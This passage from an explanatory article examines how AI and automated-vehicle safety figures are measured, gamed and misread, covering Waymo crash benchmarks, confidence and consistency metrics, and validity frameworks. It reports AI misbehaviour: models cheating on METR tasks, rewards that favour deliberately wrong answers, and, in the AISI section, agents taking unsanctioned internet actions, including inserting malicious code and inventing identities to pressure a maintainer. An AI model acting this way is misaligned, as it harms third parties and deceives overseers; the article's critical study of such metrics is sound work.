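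Because the mileage is missing, Jang compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate. Among crashes serious enough to compare, the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit the vehicle in front about 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the two were equally common.

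These results suggest that automated vehicles have a different mix of crashes, but they cannot show that the vehicles crash less. If a fleet's single-vehicle crashes stayed the same and all its other crashes doubled, the single-vehicle share would fall without anyone being safer. Jang's paper is also a single-author preprint that relies on a language model to classify the crashes. The model's classifications matched the crash types implied by the official form 74% of the time, although the errors that Jang could check made the single-vehicle difference look smaller than it was.

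### Crashes per mile

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate crash rates. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) covers its first 7.14 million miles without a human driver. The rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower than the human benchmark, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. The same team extended the work to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the newest of these comparisons to have passed peer review. The reduction was largest for crashes between vehicles at intersections.

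Waymo's website now applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026. The rates below are crashes per million miles. The ranges are calculated from the published counts and account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not for error in the human benchmark.

| Severity of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% range | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
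| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% | 841 |

The top row has the widest range because it is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo does not yet give a separate figure for deaths, because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. Intersections account for nearly half of the reduction of 841 injury crashes. The percentage reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48%.

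Teoh and colleagues provide the best independent check. They counted 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% range 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Nobody died in the Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one fatal crash over the same distance, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower.

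### Calculating crashes avoided

The number of crashes avoided is a difference between an estimate and a count:

Crashes avoided = human crash rate × miles driven − observed crashes

For injury crashes, the human benchmark gives 3.77 × 271.3, or about 1,023 expected crashes. Waymo's rate gives 0.67 × 271.3, or about 182 recorded crashes. The difference is 841, which matches the published figure. The expected number, and therefore the difference, depends on the benchmark.

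Suppose a company's automated vehicles drive 10 million miles on city streets and have 12 injury crashes, none of them serious. All the human rates in this table are also invented.

| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Expected | Observed | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets, police records | 2.0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| City streets, corrected for unreported crashes | 2.9 | 29 | 12 | 17 |
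| All roads including motorways, police records | 1.2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Only the quiet streets the company uses, police records | 1.0 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| City streets, serious injuries only | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Depending on the benchmark, the company could claim that the same driving avoided 17 crashes or concede that it caused 2. The 12 observed crashes are also compatible with a long-run average of about 6 to 21 over that distance, so even with the first benchmark, the result could be anywhere from 14 crashes avoided to 1 extra.

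Correcting for unreported crashes has a large effect on Waymo's figures. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so it divides the recorded number by 0.68. Without that correction, the 841 avoided crashes would fall to about 510 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Some correction is clearly right, because Waymo has to report its injury crashes and many human drivers do not. But the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. Corrections for minor crashes are less certain. Waymo's page gives the unreported share of property-damage crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, and using the second figure instead of the first would raise the benchmark by about a third.

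Location matters at least as much, since Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A national average would suit neither city. Waymo also adjusts each city's benchmark to the districts where its taxis drive most, because human crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas. This seems fairer than using a city average, but it makes the benchmark depend on another model.

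Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at only 1.27 per million miles. They did not correct for unreported crashes or adjust for district, and they studied a different area and different years. They also left out Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported, which lowered Waymo's rate to 0.31. Over the 82.4 million miles Waymo has driven around San Francisco, Waymo's own rates imply 498 fewer injury crashes, while the rates from Teoh and colleagues imply 79. The percentage reductions, 90% and 76%, are much closer. A percentage is the better figure to quote because it is less sensitive than a count to anything that raises or lowers both rates, but it can still change a lot with the severity threshold. For reportable crashes of all severities, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco.

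The units also have to match. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's rate counts its own vehicles that crashed, so it should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make an average fleet look much worse than average.

Researchers must also choose which human drivers to compare automated vehicles with. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a vehicle safe. Streetsblog USA (2026) also objects that the human standard is far too low. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It does not claim that these results show its vehicles are safe enough. Drivers of newer cars are a stricter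 comparison group that researchers can already measure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars, so using the stricter group made little difference.

Finally, the formula assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile that a person would have driven. Waymo's table only compares its crashes with those of people driving the same distance. But Waymo also claims in a company update that it prevents about one serious-injury crash every 8 days, which depends on this assumption. Some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train, and taxis also drive empty between trips. At Waymo's published rates, the service would avoid no injury crashes if less than about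 18% of its miles replaced human driving. The true share is probably well above that, but if it is below 100%, the number of injury crashes avoided must be lower than 841.

### Four mismatches

Lin, Guo and colleagues describe four mismatches that can prevent accurate operating data from supporting a comparison: construct, exposure, domain, and capture.

A construct mismatch occurs when the event measured is not the property claimed. Disengagements are the obvious example, but injury counts can also mislead, because a driverless car may have nobody inside to injure. About half of the Waymo vehicles in the reportable driverless crashes were empty. In Jang's sample of more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure for occupied driverless vehicles was 44%, so empty vehicles explained about two fifths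 of the gap. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is good evidence against empty cars explaining the whole result.

Comparing counts without accounting for differences in opportunity, such as miles driven, creates an exposure mismatch. Waymo's figure for serious-injury crashes avoided rose 57%, from 35 in its December 2025 edition to 55 in its June 2026 edition, while its mileage rose 59%. The rate was about 0.2 avoided crashes per million miles in both editions, so the count rose because Waymo's cars drove more, not because they drove more safely.

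A system's domain is the set of conditions in which it operates. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its vehicles have driven few miles, and its current cities get little snow. Roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less accounted for 48% of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, compared with 8% of the crashes involving human drivers. They could not adjust for this difference because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit. In Austin, they found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this result is based on two crashes, so it is weak evidence of how the service performs in a new city.

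Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, which a person has to supervise, are even harder to compare with human driving under the same conditions. Drivers can switch them on where the road is easy and off where it isn't, and may prevent crashes that the system would have caused. Suppose, hypothetically, that people crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million in cities. A system that has no effect on safety, but that drivers use on motorways for 90% of its miles, would have 1.2 crashes per million miles. It would appear 40% safer than people who split their miles equally between the two, who would average 2. A fair study would compare the same kinds of road and credit any benefit to the person and the system together.

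Capture mismatches arise from how events get into the data. In Jang's full set of crashes, the automated vehicle was the only one towed in 791 cases, and the other vehicle was towed in 159. The other vehicle had usually hit the automated one, which was often stationary, so heavier damage is unlikely to explain the difference. A fleet tows any vehicle that can't resume driving itself, and a broken sensor is enough to prevent that. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes appeared to make up about ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crash qualified as severe.

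Companies also write the descriptions that researchers read. Jang's language model classified some crashes as too minor to report because the description omitted a fact recorded elsewhere on the form. This happened in 18% of crashes with a deployed airbag and 46% of those in which a police agency was named. Such omissions make a fleet look safer if researchers rely on the descriptions alone. Teoh and colleagues limited the problem by counting every crash with a recorded airbag deployment, regardless of its description.

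### The operator as source and interested party

The company that runs a fleet has the best records of its mileage, its sensors and what happened in each crash, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable result. Lin, Guo and colleagues call this a tension between access and independence. They do not think operators should stay out of the analysis, since outsiders could often do nothing useful without their data. Others can repeat Waymo's calculations using its downloadable files and check the crashes against NHTSA's records, but even the IIHS study had to rely on Waymo's unverified mileage figures.

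Voluntary publication also lets a company with a poor record withhold its crash rate. IIHS calculated a rate only for Waymo because it had no mileage for the other companies. California's utilities regulator, however, required driverless services in San Francisco to report their mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used those reports and found about 14 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 15.5 for human Uber drivers, and 59 to 64 for Cruise. Waymo's rate is based on only 14 crashes, too few to distinguish it from Uber's, and the companies may have recorded minor contacts differently. Still, Cruise's unfavourable rate became public only because the company had to report its mileage. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every operator to report its monthly mileage by place and mode of operation.

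An operator also chooses which results to put first. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) refocused its website on the most severe outcomes. This is reasonable because these crashes matter most and records of minor crashes involving human drivers are poor. However, the early study had also shown a smaller reduction in police-reported crashes than in injury crashes. Waymo still publishes the minor categories in its data files, where fewer readers will find them.

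*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) addresses these problems with 15 recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE), which is the evaluation of automated vehicles after deployment. To make their comparisons valid, researchers should match the crashes and miles of the two groups, measure the uncertainty, and prefer assumptions that understate the vehicles' safety when a bias remains. Teoh and colleagues made such an assumption when they counted every "maybe" as a reportable crash. Other recommendations ask for full descriptions of the data, the fleet and each step of the analysis. The rest limit what researchers should conclude, such as not assuming that a reduction in minor crashes also applies to severe ones.

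Seven of the checklist's 15 authors worked for companies developing automated vehicles, four of them for Waymo. The others came from universities, insurers and research institutes. The group included people who know the data, but companies also helped write the standard for judging their own results. The checklist is designed to leave the choice of data and method to the researcher, so two studies could follow it and still use different benchmarks. Waymo's researchers have assessed one of their own papers against it. Critics can challenge that assessment more easily because they can go through it item by item, but the checklist cannot show that the underlying mileage or crash reports are accurate.

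### Chatbots and software agents

Chatbots and software agents have no agreed unit like the mile. An operator could count users, conversations, messages or actions, and an agent may finish one refund in three actions and another in 50. If an update makes the agent take twice as many actions per refund, its rate of harm per action can halve while the number of harmed customers stays the same. Completed refund requests would be a better unit for a shop that uses the agent, but not for comparing the agent with a chatbot that answers medical questions.

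A human baseline is often missing too. The shop has one if it kept records of the clerks who used to handle refunds, but the comparison could still be unfair to the agent. If the shop logs everything the agent does but learned of clerks' mistakes only from complaints, some of the clerks' harmful payments are missing from its records, just as some human crashes are missing from police records. It is hard to choose a comparison group for a general chatbot, because people ask it things they might otherwise have asked a doctor, a friend, a search engine or nobody.

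The most serious difference from vehicle crashes is that much of the harm from chatbots is hard to see. A crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag is likely to leave a record whether or not the company wants one. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice about a medicine, the harm may occur days later at home, and both the patient and the operator may fail to connect it with the conversation. An operator may find no such cases because it looked only at its own logs, which end before the harm occurs.

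## How figures are inflated, disputed and misread

An operator that looks only at its own logs may undercount harm without meaning to. Once managers, customers or regulators reward a particular number, the operator also has a reason to improve that number whether or not harm falls. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when a government uses them to control the economy. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more generally, as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

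The law can apply even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose the shop has ten versions of its refund agent and launches the one with the highest average confidence. If the versions succeed about equally often, the shop has picked the most overconfident one. Facebook's proactive rate could also improve when the company acted on fewer of its users' complaints.

### Raising confidence scores

The shop can raise average confidence by giving the agent easier work. Suppose the agent reports 95% confidence on every refund request, and the shop adds 1,000,000 questions about delivery dates, on which the agent reports 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time. Average confidence rises to 97%. The Brier score improves from 0.0475 to 0.0287 and the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.67, although the agent handles refunds as before and its scores still can't separate good refunds from bad ones. The AUROC rises because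 many of the new pairs match a correct delivery date with a failed refund, and the delivery date has the higher confidence. Separate figures for each type of request would reveal this.

Recalibrating on the test set is a subtler problem. Correcting an agent's scores is legitimate, but an operator who fits the correction and measures calibration on the same cases will understate the error. Suppose the shop tests the agent on 200 disputes, sorts them by confidence into ten groups of 20, and replaces each score with its group's success rate. The ECE on those groups is then 0 by construction. But if the true success rate was 70% at every confidence level, the groups differed only by chance, and the corrected scores would be wrong by about 8 percentage points on average for new disputes. A reader should ask for the ECE on cases that were not used to fit the correction.

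An operator can also raise average confidence by leaving out the cases the agent refused. The more informative version of the refund agent reports 99% confidence on 900,000 requests and 59% on the other 100,000. If it passes those 100,000 to a clerk and the shop drops them from the report, average confidence rises from 95% to 99%. The handover may be good practice, but the shop should also publish coverage, the share of all requests included in the average. Here, coverage has fallen to 90%.

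Even with full coverage, a mean may not show the failures that matter most. If the shop pays automatically whenever confidence exceeds 95%, the most useful extra figure is the number of failures above that threshold. The agent that reports 99% confidence on 900,000 requests has 9,000 such failures.

### A reward for wrong answers

Training a model to be well calibrated can give it an incentive to answer wrongly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, analyse when this happens. They start from the usual reward for training reasoning models, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward encourages guessing, because a wrong guess scores no lower than declining to answer, so they subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence.

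One candidate for the penalty is the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. A model that states confidence c then receives

1 + ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

Both logarithms are zero or negative, so they act as penalties, and they have no lower limit. A model that has probability p of being right and reports it honestly expects

p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

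With the Brier penalty instead, the honest model's expected reward is p². Under either rule, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The table gives the expected reward for an honest answer.

| Chance of being right | With the logarithmic penalty | With the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.31 | 0.09 |
| 50% | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| 65% | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.81 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right does better by answering wrongly on purpose. The Brier penalty creates no such incentive at this size.

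If a model honestly reports its probability p of being right, a small increase in p raises its expected reward only if the points for a right answer exceed the extra penalty that a right answer brings, meaning the penalty after a right answer minus the penalty after a wrong one. For the Brier score, this extra penalty is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so one point for a right answer is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed number of points is enough. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule can meet the condition if right answers earn enough points.

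The theoretical failure may be small in practice. If a right answer earned 10 points, the logarithmic penalty would reward deliberate errors only on questions where the model had less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. A bounded penalty can also fail if it is too large, as it did when Tan, Lin and colleagues doubled the Brier penalty. Damani and colleagues warn that training for calibration alone, as some earlier methods did, has the same weakness whichever score it uses.

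Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both from many of the questions. Rewarding correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37. Subtracting the Brier penalty from that reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the penalty reduced the ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still a large error. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward.

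A refund agent can get a perfect Brier score of 0 by deciding every request wrongly and reporting 0% confidence each time. This exploit shows up in the agent's accuracy, which is 0%.

### Raising consistency rates

Storing answers is probably the easiest way to make an agent consistent. Suppose the refund agent succeeds 95% of the time on every type of request, and the shop saves its first response to each type and reuses it. The agent now always succeeds on about 95% of types and always fails on the rest. Its outcome consistency rises from 0.81 to 1 and its pass^8 from 0.66 to 0.95, but it still fails on 50,000 requests a month.

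Fixing the randomness setting has a similar but weaker effect. Either practice is fair if customers get the same system. Otherwise, the shop should publish the consistency rate with the cache off and the randomness at its normal setting. If the cache also runs in live use, the shop should publish the share of live requests the cache answers, since real customers seldom send identical messages.

The tester also chooses the paraphrases. "I want a refund" and "I would like a refund" are nearly the same text, whereas a customer might write "third time asking, box was empty, sort it out". Suppose the agent gives its usual decision on 99% of mild paraphrases and 80% of difficult ones. A test with nine mild paraphrases for every difficult one would produce a rate of 97%. Readers also need the lowest rate for any group of wordings, preferably drawn from real messages.

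An agent that refuses every refund is consistent under any paraphrase and never pays a fraudulent claim. It may also pass some tests of ability. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks, presumably because the right outcome was to leave the booking unchanged. A do-nothing agent would also have a pass^k of 38% for every k, since it does the same thing each time. Measuring the share of legitimate requests that the agent refuses would reveal the problem.

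### Raising prevented-harm counts

In the refund agent's first month, the filter blocked 1,899 actions, 900 of them correctly, and prevented 90 harms. The shop could multiply the published count without preventing many more harms. The table shows the results of three separate changes.

| Change | Blocks reported | Correct by the original definition | Harms prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,899 | 900 | 90 |
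| Wider definition | 21,899 | 900 | 90 |
| Lower threshold | 10,940 | 950 | 95 |
| Retries counted | 9,999 | 9,000 | 90 |

Under the wider definition, the shop also counts 20,000 requests a month that arrive after the returns deadline. The agent was already refusing these requests, so nothing changes for customers. The new definition may well be an improvement, but the operator should report the count under both definitions for at least one period so readers can see how much of the rise comes from the new definition.

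With the lower threshold, the filter catches 95% of attempts instead of 90%, but it also blocks 1% of benign requests instead of 0.1%. The count grows nearly sixfold, although the filter prevents only five more harms, and 9,990 customers with benign requests have to complain or try again. Precision falls from 47% to about 9%, so reporting it would reveal the change.

Precision does not correct for retries. Suppose a script resends each of the 900 caught attempts nine more times and the filter blocks every copy. Correct blocks rise to 9,000 and precision rises to 90%, but the number of prevented harms stays at 90. A reader therefore needs the number of distinct people or original requests behind the blocks. Retries may also signal growing danger, because a filter whose verdict varies may eventually let one through.

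### Disputed error and accuracy rates

Two American cases show what can happen when officials question a published rate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. According to Healthcare Dive, the company put its rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

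The Texas attorney general alleged that Pieces Technologies' figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major hospitals in the state used the product. In 2024 the two sides signed a five-year assurance of voluntary compliance. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. According to Healthcare Dive, the company said the agreement was not a financial settlement.

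The agreement leaves open whether the rate was right, because it is not a court's finding. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no critical hallucinations to show with 95% confidence that they occur less than once in 100,000 summaries. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, which was enough material, but a reader would need to know how many were checked, how reliably the person or program checking them detected errors, and which errors counted as critical. Even at the advertised limit, 5.4 million summaries could contain up to 54 critical hallucinations.

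The other case concerns Workado's program for classifying text as human-written or AI-generated, which the company advertised as more than 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, alleged that Workado lacked competent and reliable evidence for this claim. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the complaint also alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic text accurately, whereas customers mostly submitted marketing material. On non-academic text, its accuracy was around 53%.

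Workado agreed to a consent order, so no court ruled on the allegations. After a public comment period, the FTC voted 3-0 to approve the final order. The company may not claim that a detector is effective unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and submit compliance reports.

The FTC's analysis of the order applies the 53% to AI-generated text outside academic writing, while its press release on the proposed settlement applies it to general-purpose content. The first would be the share of AI-generated text that the detector caught, and would not measure how often it mislabeled human writing as AI-generated. The second sounds like overall accuracy, and guessing would be 50% accurate if half the texts were human. Under either reading, the gap between 98% and 53% is an extreme case of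 testing on easier material than customers use. Reporting results for each kind of text, with separate error rates for human and AI-generated writing, would have exposed the gap.

The FTC has continued to act against false claims about AI products in 2026, but the best-known cases concern whether a product did what its seller promised, not a published accuracy rate. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over allegations that they falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered "active listening" service for advertisers. National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026) describes a settlement with Air AI that mainly concerned promises about earnings and refunds, though the FTC also alleged that it misrepresented how well its services performed. The proposed judgment was $18 million,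 most of which the FTC suspended because the defendants could not pay.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies for false statements about those capabilities. In July, the FTC also proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, under which ordinary hallucinations, which come from technical limits, would not by themselves count as deception (Mondaq, *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, 2026). A company could therefore sell a model that makes mistakes, but the Workado case suggests that it could still face enforcement for misstating the model's error rate.

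### Honest figures that are easy to misread

A figure can mislead even when its publisher explains it carefully. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

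How an evaluator counts cheating can change a model's success rate considerably. Suppose that in 100 attempts a model passes 40 times without cheating, passes 30 times by cheating, and fails 30 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The effect on a time horizon can be much larger. If success declines only slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in the success rate greatly changes the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The largest of METR's three time-horizon values is about 24 times the smallest.

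Which of the three values is most useful depends on the reader's question. A company that wants to know how much legitimate work the model can do should prefer the strictest scoring. Someone worried about what a model might achieve by any means could learn more from the other two. Quoting one value without its scoring rule would mislead either reader. For safety, the share of attempts that involved cheating may be more informative than any of the time horizons.

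The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, contains another figure that is easy to misuse. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

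AISI recorded the 8% misbehaviour rate after deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the tested systems were not the ones the public can use. Some prompts also contained a mistake that made the task appear impossible within the intended limits. The figure therefore does not show how often AI agents misbehave in general. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* similarly warns against treating the result as a failure rate for commercial products.

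The average also combines very different models. The last column below is calculated from AISI's figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had included more runs of the other five models, the overall share would have fallen without any change in behaviour, just as adding easy questions raises the shop's average confidence. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions but states that they were not 19 separate incidents, since most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

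The same record could be summarised as "Agents behaved as intended in 92% of runs", which would be accurate but misleadingly reassuring, because it leaves out an attempted attack on people who had no part in the test. The absence of harm is also weak evidence of safety, because AISI judged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding. AISI can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, so the figure is best read as evidence that it can happen.

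### Automated judges of safety

AISI identified the unsanctioned actions through both automated scans of the transcripts and expert reading. Many evaluators rely on a language model alone to decide whether a response is harmful, as Larsen did when measuring refusals. The resulting safety figure depends on the judging model as well as the system under test.

Fandina, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *How Safe is Your Safety Metric?*, tested whether language models used as safety judges score consistently when the form of the input changes. They collected a model's responses to 1,000 prompts designed to produce harmful answers, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o rate each prompt-response pair for harmfulness from 1 to 5. They then joined pairs in groups of four, using only pairs that the same judge had scored 4 or 5, and had it score the combined texts. GPT-3.5 gave a safe score of 1 or 2 to 203 of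 1,000 such texts, while GPT-4o did so for 2.

GPT-4o was much less reliable when safe and unsafe material appeared together. Fandina and colleagues joined 16 pairs at a time and changed only their order. GPT-4o scored 80% of the texts as safe when the safest pairs came first, about 40% when the order was random, and 1% when the most harmful pairs came first. Reordering the same material should not change the result this much, even if people might disagree about how to score a mixture.

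The study used one set of prompts, and both judges are now old, so these percentages may not apply to current models. Its texts are also artificial because they join unrelated exchanges. The order effect is still worth checking for the refund agent, because a fraudulent conversation often starts with several harmless messages. A judge that gives too much weight to the beginning would miss the fraud, and the shop would report too few unsafe conversations. The shop could place the suspicious exchange at the start of some test conversations and at the end of others, then publish the share of verdicts that change.

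A judge that calls every conversation safe would pass this check perfectly, so the shop also needs to compare a sample of verdicts with those of trained people. Adding more automated judges can't replace that comparison, because they may all misread the same material. Caban makes this point about agreement in general and adds that such checks are often missing. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents in Caban's survey, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges. Caban chose the papers to illustrate known problems, so the share may be lower in the field as a whole.

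## What must accompany a number before it counts as evidence

Suppose the shop's directors have to decide whether the refund agent may keep paying refunds without a clerk's approval. The three figures in the monthly report may all be accurate, but they help the directors only if someone can explain how they relate to the risk of harmful payments.

### The validity argument

An explanation of this kind has four parts. The claim is what the shop wants the directors to accept, such as "the agent is safe enough to work without a clerk". The property is what would make the claim true, here a low rate of harmful payments. The measure is what the shop counts, perhaps the harmful payments that customers report. The fourth part is the reasons to think the measure tracks the property in the setting where the agent works. Those reasons are weak if many victims never notice a harmful payment, however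 carefully the shop counts the reports.

Stanford HAI notes that validity depends on the claim, so the shop needs a separate argument for each claim it wants a figure to support.

Caban takes three kinds of validity from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, and each exposes a weakness in one of the shop's figures. Content validity is how fully a test covers what it is supposed to measure. A consistency test that only repeats identical requests has low content validity, because customers also rephrase, write in other languages and change the subject halfway through. The same problem affects whole collections of tests. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned hallucination and 31.2% reliable performance. The analysis found no questions about evading human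 oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

Criterion validity is a measure's agreement with an outside standard, either at the time or later. For a confidence score, the standard could be a clerk's check of whether each refund was right. A shop that tests its agent on simulated customers also needs to know whether the results predict success with real ones. Caban describes a study that compared simulated and real customers on the retail tasks from *τ-bench*, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were also more polite than real people and asked more questions.

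Construct validity is a broader requirement. A measure has it if it agrees with other measures of the same property and is unaffected by unrelated changes. A prevented-harm count should rise and fall with independent estimates of prevented harm, such as those made by investigating a sample of blocks. It should also be the same whether a script sends a blocked request once or ten times, but a raw count of blocks increases with each repeat.

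### Gaps in existing safety measures

Many published safety tests would leave the directors with similar gaps. Yu and colleagues, who proposed weighting a model's failure rate by how often users make harmful requests, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only for risks the designers had already identified, typically by running a fixed list of prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of a known type of risk, and only 2 looked for risks nobody had anticipated.

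A pass-or-fail rate was the main or only result in 166 of the benchmarks (79%). Such a rate gives a rude reply the same weight as instructions for making a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished degrees of severity, and only 14 of those justified their scale with earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. Of all the benchmarks, only 72 documented their blind spots.

A fixed list of known risks is useful because it lets people compare models on the same tests. But people misread the results when they apply them to risks that are not on the list. Yu and colleagues recommend calling such results observed frequencies instead of probabilities, since test prompts are not a sample of what users will ask.

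*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review, found a similar pattern in measures of AI ethics. It extracted 791 measures from 257 papers, most published between 2017 and 2023. About 57% of the measures assessed the model, 43% its output and 25% how users interact with the output (some measures fell into more than one group). Nearly half concerned fairness, so the review is only partly about safety. It also found that many measures came with no guidance on what value should prompt someone to act. Without that guidance, the shop could know that its consistency rate is 97% and still not know whether that is good enough.

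### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues, who described the four mismatches in crash data, propose preventing them with an "evaluation contract", a written list of the assumptions that must hold before operating data can support a comparison between systems. The list has five items rather than four because they treat control over the data separately from how events get recorded.

Suppose the shop wants to claim that the agent is safer than the clerks who used to handle refunds. First, it has to define what it means by "safer" and show that the measured outcome represents it, so it would compare harmful payments and leave out blocked actions. Second, it has to report exposure, which it could measure in completed refund requests. Third, it has to state the domain, meaning the kinds of case the claim covers. If the clerks handled all the difficult disputes and the agent handles only simple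 returns, the agent could look safer even if it is worse at both kinds of case.

The fourth item is a description of how events were detected, classified and made available. If the shop knows of the clerks' mistakes only from complaints, it could count the agent's mistakes the same way. The last item is governance, which covers who can see the data, who chose the comparison group, and whether anyone outside the shop can repeat the analysis.

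Lin and colleagues want evaluators to start from the claim and then decide what data they need, instead of starting from the data they happen to have. They also want this done before deployment, because some information can't be recovered afterwards. For example, if nobody recorded how many refunds a shop's clerks handled, their error rate can't be calculated later.

The contract has not yet been tested in practice. Lin and colleagues present it as a concept drawn from a single industry and leave its use elsewhere to future work. It also makes assumptions visible without verifying them, so a shop could complete all five items and still be wrong about one.

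### Safety cases

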